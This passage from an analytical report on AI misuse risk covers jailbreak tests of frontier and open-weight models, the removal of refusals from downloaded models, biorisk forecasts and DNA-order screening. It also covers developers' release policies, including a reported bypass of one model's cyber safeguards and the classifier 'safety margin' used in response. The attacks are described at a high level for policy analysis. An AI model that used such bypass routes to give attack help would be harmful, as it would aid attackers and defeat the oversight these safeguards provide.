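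Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a fair point about catastrophic harm, but it doesn't explain why two competitors' models resisted the same attacks. Anthropic attributed its model's result to sustained investment in safeguards. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI had also worked with OpenAI to test and improve GPT-5's safeguards. That work may have prepared later OpenAI models for this style of attack, but it can't explain the equally good result for Anthropic's model.

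Which models are poorly protected can change quickly. In July, F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, the lowest among the latest flagship models. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third, at 93.31. This is a different test, so it doesn't show what a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.7 would cost. But a rapid improvement would fit FAR.AI's claim, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use.

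### Open-weight models as a route

In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model. The model refused every direct harmful request. Under three kinds of attack, it complied with between 98% and 100% of requests in every domain and kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. One attack took only about 15 minutes because it reused a jailbreak already published for the previous version. The contrast between the model's responses to direct requests and to attacks supports a warning in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that two systems with similar scores on ordinary harmful requests can differ greatly in how easily an attacker bypasses their safeguards.

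Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own online service. DeepSeek could still block them on that service by fixing the model or adding classifiers, but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

FAR.AI's research shows how easily a user can switch to a less protected model. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for their tests, then rated the requests with open-weight models because closed ones often refused.

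Closed models aren't always better protected than open-weight ones, though. In a pilot published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, single questions about terrorist activity without using jailbreaks. About a third of the nearly 2,500 answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The difference was larger between models with their original training and two whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

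The largest open-weight models are somewhat protected from misuse because they are hard to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But one person with enough hardware could remove its refusals and offer the modified model as an online service. Attackers would then need only an account, and the operator might keep no records.

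### What a four-month lead buys

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The gap may be wider in dangerous skills than in general ability. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a 32-step simulated cyberattack. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. An attack that stalls halfway may achieve nothing, unless a skilled person can take over. By contrast, F5 Labs placed GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on its general measure of capability. In August, F5 Labs said the capability gap was narrowing while the security gap stayed the same.

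Suppose a new closed model could give attackers help that adds 400 expected deaths a year, and that no earlier model helps them. If the closed model's safeguards hold until an open model catches up four months later, they prevent a third of a year's harm, or about 133 expected deaths. After that, they no longer keep this level of help from anyone who can use the open model.

The benefit is smaller if the danger grows gradually. If the best model's help would add 400 deaths a year, and that figure is rising by 120 a year, a model four months behind would add 360. Even perfect safeguards on every closed model would then prevent only 40 deaths a year for as long as the lead lasted. A four-month lead therefore matters most when a new model crosses an important threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through a step that used to require an expert.

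The lead also helps less against long projects. In the earlier 300-day example, an attacker with full help from the start had a 4% chance of success. An attacker who has to wait 120 days for an open model has 180 days left and a chance of about 1.8%. But one who starts after the open model's release has the full 4% chance.

The value of the delay also depends on what defenders do with it. In cybersecurity, they can use the stronger closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent tool. Four months may be enough to fix widely used software that updates itself, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals or factories. In biology, four months is hardly enough to build a vaccine stockpile or bring new controls on DNA orders into effect. Governments would have to start that work before the dangerous model appeared, using the closed model's results as a warning. Filtering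 an open model's training data could lengthen the delay in one subject, as long as nobody restored the missing knowledge.

### Do strong safeguards only move attackers elsewhere?

Displacement is the movement of attackers from a well-protected target to a weaker one. In the table of added deaths, every group that fails with the first model is assumed to try the second. In the row where the second model raises the chance of success to 2%, the two models add 63 deaths a year if all of these groups switch, 34 if half do and 4 if none do. The share of attackers who switch is probably the least certain number in this calculation.

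Some organised attackers switch between whatever AI models are available. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found evidence that members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, had used models from six companies to plan violence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which accompanies an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, reports that the group's cells trained one another in jailbreaking. One company's refusals would have done little to hinder such a group. The evidence does not show, however, that a weaker model would have been good enough for a catastrophic attack.

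Displacement can make some attackers harder to catch. The operator of a hosted model has a record of each user's account and conversations that it can report to the police, but no operator has such a record once someone moves to a private copy of an open-weight model. If a company's refusals drive people away before its monitoring team notices them, the company's misuse figures will improve while the authorities lose a chance to intervene.

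Trying several hosted models is risky for the attacker. If each of four companies has an independent 10% chance of noticing the attempt and acting on it, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. FAR.AI describes this as a race between finding a vulnerable model and either giving up or attracting attention. An attacker who goes straight to a downloaded open model avoids this risk, but needs suitable hardware and is limited to the help that model can give.

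How much an attacker loses by switching to a less protected model depends on the task. For phishing and ordinary malware, a slightly older model is often good enough, so strong safeguards on the best models may mostly send criminals to other models. A less capable model is more likely to fall short when a novice needs help with failed laboratory work. Strong safeguards on the best models therefore probably prevent more harm in biology than in everyday cybercrime, especially as FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models it tested. These safeguards are less useful against experts, who need less help and can more easily adapt an open model.

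Until recently, Gleave was pessimistic about stopping people who want to use AI for maximum harm. The Cognitive Revolution now describes him as relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse, partly because of strong results from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the same summary, damaging attacks are likely before long if the weaker models stay as they are. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, likewise thinks that any major misuse incident in the near or medium term will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards.

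If so, the next improvement in safeguards would do the most good at the companies furthest behind. A leading developer can't install classifiers on a competitor's model, but it can publish how its own classifiers work and share the attacks it discovers. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A company starting from published methods should need less time. That matters because open models are only about four months behind.

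## How much risk do experts expect to remain, and what does DNA synthesis screening add?

An attacker who has switched to a badly protected or downloaded model may still have to get past DNA-order screening. How much harm screening prevents depends on how likely a successful attack would be without it. There are hardly any data on this likelihood, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it.

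### What the experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* was the largest such survey when it appeared in July 2025. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents then gave new forecasts for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities and for several safeguards. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

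| What respondents assumed | Median expert's forecast for the year | Expected deaths, at 100,000 per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (baseline) | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 |

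The figures in the last column are minimums, because an epidemic had to cause at least 100,000 deaths to count. The superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to the capability questions. This is mildly reassuring, because in an earlier tournament superforecasters generally put catastrophic biological risks lower than the experts did (Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*).

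Individual estimates vary widely around the median. In a later survey by the same institute, which asked 77 respondents a slightly broader question, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

With a spread that wide, the choice of average matters. If five forecasters answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is about 1.3%. Someone who finds all five equally credible should use the mean to calculate expected harm, although one unusually high answer can dominate it. The median is more stable, but it doesn't reflect how much higher the risk would be if the most worried forecaster is right.

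### What the 0.4% depends on

The Forecasting Research Institute obtained the 0.4% by asking about the influenza scenario, where the risk without safeguards is 1.25%. The safeguards therefore remove 0.85 percentage points of the 0.95-point increase in risk, or about 89%. This figure is approximate because the forecasts are rounded and the median expert may be a different person at each step. Press coverage, including TIME's, tends to compare the 0.4% with the 1.5% instead, which gives a reduction of about 92% in the added risk.

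The 0.4% forecast assumes much stricter safeguards than were in place in 2026, so it is not an estimate of the risk that remains today. Respondents had to imagine that leading models could only be released with closed weights, that AI companies protected them against jailbreaks, and that major economies required DNA synthesis companies to screen both customers and orders. The first condition does not hold, because developers still release capable open-weight models.

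The institute treated closed weights and jailbreak protection as one measure and screening as the other. It charted their separate effects, but its headline figure is for the two together. Combined, they leave about 11% of the increase in risk. If they work independently and equally well, simple arithmetic implies that each leaves about a third of the increase, and either one alone would bring the risk down to roughly 0.6%. If one accounts for nearly all of the reduction, a government that adopts only the other would still face a risk close to 1.25%.

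The forecast also depends on how well people comply with the legal requirement to screen. The institute's summary gives no compliance rate, so respondents may have assumed anything from perfect enforcement to a law with many gaps. If they assumed full compliance, but half of all attackers could in fact avoid the rules, the risk would be about 0.8%.

A conditional forecast is also not an estimate of cause and effect. If every major economy has passed a screening law, governments are probably taking biological threats seriously in other ways too, with better policing and disease surveillance. Some of the drop to 0.4% may reflect those other measures. Similarly, some of the rise to 1.5% may reflect other advances in AI, since AI that has matched the virologists early has probably advanced early at other things too.

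### What DNA synthesis companies check

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a genetic sequence as text and receives the physical DNA. Before making it, the company can compare the sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. It can also check whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the order. The customer check matters because many scientists who study dangerous viruses have good reasons to order parts of them, so a match on the list doesn't by itself show that the customer intends harm.

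Screening can stop an attempt that every AI safeguard has missed, because it doesn't rely on anyone having noticed the user's conversation with the model. In the earlier example of ten groups, a model's full help adds 400 expected deaths a year to the 100 expected without AI. Suppose screening stops 76% of all groups, whether or not they had help.

| | Deaths added by AI, no screening | Deaths added by AI, with screening | Deaths expected without AI, with screening |
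|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model whose safeguards fail for 10% of groups | 40 | 10 | 24 |
| Downloaded model with no working safeguards | 400 | 96 | 24 |

Screening prevents about ten times as many AI-related deaths in the second row, where the other safeguards have failed. It also cuts the deaths expected without AI from 100 to 24, which no safeguard on an AI model can do.

If screening also lowers the 0.3% baseline, AI must account for more than 0.1 percentage points of the 0.4% forecast. For example, if screening cut the baseline to 0.2%, AI would still be adding 0.2 points. Alternatively, experts may think screening hardly affects the baseline, perhaps because much of that risk comes from laboratory accidents or governments. The institute's later survey explicitly counted accidental releases as human-caused.

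### Who has to screen?

The 76% is hypothetical, but it shows how coverage limits screening. It comes from assuming that companies that screen handle 80% of orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones they receive, and that attackers choose a supplier at random. If half the attackers instead look for a supplier that doesn't screen and find one, screening stops only 38%. Better software at the companies that already screen could raise that to 40% at most.

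Screening coverage is uneven, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. When TIME covered the forecasting study in 2025, DNA synthesis companies had no legal obligation to screen the sequences they received. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that executive orders under both Biden and Trump instead made federal funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen.

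That condition applies to publicly funded researchers, who are among the people least likely to be planning an attack. It may still protect against others, because a supplier that wants to sell to these researchers has to set up screening and may then apply it to everybody. But a supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore the condition. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes closing this gap by screening all orders, including private ones, verifying customers and requiring companies to report those who fail the check. It also proposes licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, which order screening doesn't cover.

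The British government's October 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would make screening a legal duty if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. National rules also have limited effect because synthetic DNA is easy to mail across borders. Transformer argues for matching laws across countries, since otherwise a buyer refused in one could order from another.

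### Could AI weaken both barriers at once?

An AI model might weaken DNA synthesis screening by helping attackers get around it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) includes such help among the AI capabilities that would raise the risk. If a model gave this help, screening would fail more often against the attackers who had already got past the AI company's safeguards.

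Suppose those safeguards fail for 10% of attackers, and screening misses 10% of attackers without AI help and 30% of those with it. Then 3% of attackers (30% of 10%) get past both barriers. Multiplying 10% by screening's overall miss rate of 12% would give only 1.2%, because that rate includes attackers without AI help.

*Resilient Biosecurity* (2025) argues that filters on AI output and screening of DNA orders both rely on a computer's ability to recognise a harmful protein. Whether a protein is harmful depends on its shape and on how it behaves inside a cell, which even advanced models can't reliably predict. A new protein that resembles nothing on a list of known threats could get past both safeguards.

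Such proteins would cause both barriers to fail together. Suppose that neither barrier can recognise 5% of attempts, and that each independently misses 5% of the rest. Both then fail on 5.2% of attempts. If better design tools raised the unrecognisable share to 20%, both would fail on about 20% of attempts, even though each barrier would work as well as before on the rest.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, tested whether screening software could recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The software could not detect them reliably before a fix. Afterwards, it flagged on average about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. This is a large improvement, and companies could install the fix quickly. However, the 97% is a share of computer designs, so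 it doesn't measure how many attackers screening would stop, and the fix covers variants of proteins already known to be dangerous. CSIS expects list-based checks to miss more AI-generated agents over time.

Safeguards on the AI tools are weak too. CSIS notes that only a handful of the specialised AI tools for biological design have any safeguards of the kind used in the Evo models, whose developers left harmful viral data out of the training set. Users have already reversed that by further training. DNA screening may therefore be the first safeguard that a skilled attacker using such tools meets. A novice following a chatbot's advice is more likely to try to copy a known pathogen, which list-based screening is good at catching. The shared blind spot is therefore mainly a problem with experts, and is not evidence that screening does little against the much larger number of novices.

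Checking people avoids the problem of recognising proteins. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that providers of biological AI tools should verify and monitor their users, as banks do to prevent money laundering. In the first of three tiers, research institutions would vouch for their own scientists. A DNA company that verified customers carefully could stop an unfamiliar sequence without understanding it. But if the AI company and the DNA company both relied on the same university to vouch for customers, one dishonest employee or stolen account could get past both. The two checks would be more independent if the DNA company also asked about the particular order.

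### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

The forecasts depend on the assumption that better AI enables more people to make a virus. Two studies from February 2026 give very different impressions of whether that is happening.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, tested novices on biology problems they could solve on a computer. Over eight sets of problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. But they did worse than the AI models working alone, so they were not getting everything they could from the models even when they only had to answer questions.

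In the other study, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, with the necessary materials and very little instruction, to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the group without AI, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI.

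These percentages correspond to about five people and four people. A rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, also estimated the effect across all the tasks, including those that people completed without finishing the sequence. They found that AI multiplied success by an estimated 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but weak evidence against a modest one.

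The computer study doesn't contradict it. Making people four times as accurate on written problems would make an attack four times as likely only if people usually failed at the stage those problems represent and AI didn't change their chances at later stages. A novice who knows the right answer can still ruin an experiment. But eight weeks may be too short for advice to help, and the models available in October 2026 are more than a year newer than those in the trial.

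### How well did the forecasters do?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested forecasters by asking 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were published (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Novices completing the core tasks without AI | Novices completing them with AI |
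|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The superforecasters did better mainly because they had a better idea of how hard laboratory work is for beginners. They expected AI to add 8 percentage points and the virologists expected 10, so the two groups were about equally wrong about AI's effect. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups could also be due to chance.

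Experts in the 2025 survey made the opposite mistake. Most expected that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, only months after the survey. Together, the two errors suggest that experts underestimate how quickly AI will pass written tests and overestimate how much passing them will help a beginner. A forecast that depends on both judgements, such as the 1.5%, could be wrong in either direction.

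The later survey gives a reason to doubt TIME's suggestion that the risk has already risen fivefold, a conclusion that comes from combining the 1.5% forecast with o3's result. Parry and colleagues questioned their respondents after August 2025, when o3's result was already public. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were mostly different people, or at least a different mixture, and they may have assumed that safeguards would hold. Even so, a group that believed the earlier conditional forecast should have given a much higher number.

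The two surveys agree more closely about practical skill. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if a future trial found that half of novices with AI completed the core tasks, and the median answer was 1.3%. The 2025 survey's figure was almost the same, at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median in the Parry survey was 0.7%, so respondents thought a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk. This suggests that experts have a fairly consistent view of how practical skill affects risk, and that the less certain step is inferring skill from test scores.

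Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 respondents forecast again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed considerably. This may be partly because respondents learned from the trial, but they had also seen each other's forecasts, which can bring estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

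### A second estimate by another method

Righetti reached similar figures by breaking the problem into parts. The model covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus, leaving out governments and other kinds of biological attack. It multiplies four quantities: the number of people who could make a virus without being stopped, the share of them who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

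Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic without AI at 0.15% a year. With no further safeguards, it rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people grows about elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold. This is because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less inclined to try than trained laboratory scientists, who make up a larger share of the capable people without AI. The added risk amounts to about 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

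The 90% range for the 1.0% figure is 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, whose medians were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

These results are similar to the survey's, which gives some support to both. But the two methods aren't independent. Righetti used data from a forecasting survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run the review. If the biosecurity community shares a mistaken idea about how many people want to cause an epidemic, both estimates will reflect it. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the second estimate came from people with different information, such as intelligence agencies.

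The gain of 10 percentage points in Righetti's scenario lies outside the rough interval calculated from the laboratory trial's results, which suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not reached this threshold. The comparison is loose, since Righetti's threshold concerns people with science degrees and a complete virus.

### Are such numbers worth having?

Critics argue that the evidence is too thin to support numerical estimates. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described studies of the subject as immature and often speculative. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop with 22 experts, is more favorable to numerical estimates but lists serious weaknesses.

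The most basic problem with these forecasts is that nobody can check them against events. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the epidemics in question haven't happened. Even a decade without one would hardly show which forecast was right. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of such a decade is 97%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. The AI models would also be different by then.

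Adding detail to a model can make its estimate look more accurate while making it less reliable, because most modellers assume that the uncertain quantities are independent. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five such quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45. Models also cover only the scenarios someone has thought of, so participants suggested treating many of their results as lower bounds.

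Careful questioning can reduce some errors. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a four-step protocol, designed to reduce overconfidence, that asks each expert for a range as well as a best guess. But no protocol can supply knowledge that the experts lack. Workshop participants thought that useful estimates require people who understand both the threat and AI development, and that such people are rare. The mistaken forecasts about the virology test are consistent with this view.

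The argument for numerical estimates is that a company that releases a model, or a government that declines to require DNA screening, is already acting on some view of the risk. A written estimate lets others see which assumption they disagree with. Without one, two people can both say "meaningful uplift" when their estimates differ by a factor of 200. Jackson and colleagues also point out that models with very different total risk estimates may still show the same safeguard helping most, which can be enough for setting priorities.

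If every figure in the 2025 survey were ten times too high, the safeguards would still remove 89% of the forecast increase in risk, so the case for preferring them to a weaker package would stand. But at the minimum epidemic size, they would prevent about 85 expected deaths a year instead of 850. If every figure were ten times too low, they would prevent 8,500. Whether to ban open-weight releases of leading models, which would heavily burden legitimate users, depends on which of these estimates is closest to the truth. DNA screening is much less burdensome and also works against attackers who never use AI, so it is easier to justify even if the lowest estimate is right.

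Researchers can test parts of the forecasts, though not the predicted epidemics themselves. Jackson and colleagues recommend using controlled trials to check individual steps of a risk model, and Parry and colleagues' respondents have already made predictions for that purpose. They expect 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. A result of 25% would mean they had again misjudged the speed of progress and, by their own answers, should roughly double their estimate of the risk.

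## How do developers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep it so?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide whether to release a model under their own written policy. These policies require stronger safeguards as a model's capabilities become more dangerous, but they give much less guidance on how to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough.

### From a capability finding to required safeguards

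OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to require.

At both levels the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such harm may be. One reader could take the phrase to allow a 1 in 100 chance a year, and another 1 in 10,000. There is a reasonable case for not setting a limit, because when estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a company could meet almost any limit by choosing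 favourable inputs. But without one, an outsider who thinks a release was too risky can't show that the company broke its own rule.

The policies also take less careful competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a deployment can be justified by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its promise to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer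 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

These clauses are based on the assumption that one careful company achieves little by holding back alone. That is only partly true, as the earlier example of two competing models illustrates. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out a harmful relaxation if OpenAI applied it strictly, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

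### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. Acting on that possibility was sensible, because waiting for proof would have meant developing the model with weaker protection. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

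OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

The evidence for the rating was strong but mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to compromise a build of a widely used browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to compromise the official release. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did solve 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6. OpenAI based the rating on the browser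 test because its result was more worrying.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. For everyone else, it relies on refusal training, classifiers and later checks for misuse. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a model that refuses more.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6. According to the system card, these tests attack the model without the classifiers and other production safeguards, so the refusal rate measures one layer and doesn't show how many requests would get through the full system. The other 8.5% would still have to get past the classifiers. If the classifiers missed 5% of those, about 0.4% of all requests would get through. If they missed half, because the same jailbreaks tend to work on both layers,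 over 4% would get through.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 also somewhat overstates Astra's improvement. In the system card's fixed tests, attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse. OpenAI reduced a related problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also ran conversations in which the attacker adapts, and counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget. These conversations are much closer to a persistent attack, but they again test the model alone.

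OpenAI's description of the threat is broader than these tests. The company assesses risk for whole campaigns, including those in which attackers split a harmful project into permissible steps across several accounts or take over a trusted user's account. The public description of the safeguards summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI has good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but without a joint failure rate for the safeguards as a whole, outsiders must take the final judgement largely on trust.

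*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers need test results from before and after a company adds safeguards. As with gpt-oss, refusals can hide part of what a model can do. Astra scored 48% on questions about failed laboratory procedures, or 63% after adjusting for refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* adds that tests with safeguards in place should be adversarial.

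### One model released as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic divides access in a similar way, but under two names. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. It used the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. This gives defenders the full capability without giving it to the public, but it relies heavily on vetting partners. An attacker who takes over a partner's account also faces fewer safeguards.

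SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order included those inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls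 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the suspension prevented very little harm from this jailbreak. The security expert Bruce Schneier took a harsher view in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), writing that users had got round the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

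The two views partly concern different questions. The safeguards let through outputs that Anthropic wanted to block, but those outputs weren't necessarily what makes the model dangerous. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the reported outputs were harmless, although Anthropic has the most to gain from that conclusion. The comparison can't show how far a more determined team would have got.

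Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user still gets some help. The classifier also flags more of the harmless requests that come up in ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and a different one could get past the classifier much more often.

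To judge the whole stack, Anthropic relied mainly on failed attacks. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, including in the bounty programme of over 1,000 hours described earlier. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Attacks on the finished product are a better test of the stack than a refusal rate for the model alone. But Anthropic's account gives no probability of catastrophic misuse based on these attacks, so it doesn't show how much risk remained on 9 June or 1 July.

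### How a safety margin works

Anthropic attributes the dispute partly to its "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. A classifier can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic sets it to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The table illustrates the idea with invented danger scores from 0 to 100. The classifier blocks any request that scores at or above the cut-off. A jailbreak makes a request look less dangerous than it is.

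| Request | Score the classifier gives | Cut-off at 70, no margin | Cut-off at 40, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine debugging | 20 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search for a common software flaw | 50 | Allowed | Blocked |
| The same search, with a jailbreak worth 25 points | 25 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Request for a working attack | 80 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same request, with a jailbreak worth 25 points | 55 | Allowed | Blocked |
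| The same request, with a jailbreak worth 60 points | 20 | Allowed | Allowed |

With the margin, someone using the 25-point jailbreak can get help finding a common flaw but not help with an attack. Anthropic puts the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category. Without the margin, the 25-point jailbreak would have produced the attack. The margin doesn't help against the 60-point jailbreak, and it also blocks defenders who have honest reasons to search for a common flaw.

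The number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of a classifier that blocks a wide margin of material around what is dangerous, because many jailbreaks will reach only material in that margin, which the developer would otherwise have allowed. Widening the margin could even increase the number of reported jailbreaks while reducing the risk.

In a later post, Anthropic described four categories of cyber request. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that professionals also need, such as developing exploits. They should allow benign uses, such as fixing known flaws. Low-risk uses fall between the high-risk and benign ones, and Anthropic allows many of them but blocks a large fraction as part of its safety margin. The boundary between high-risk and low-risk uses depends partly on what other models can do. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding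 vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, so the boundary will move as competitors improve.

### Why an estimate goes out of date

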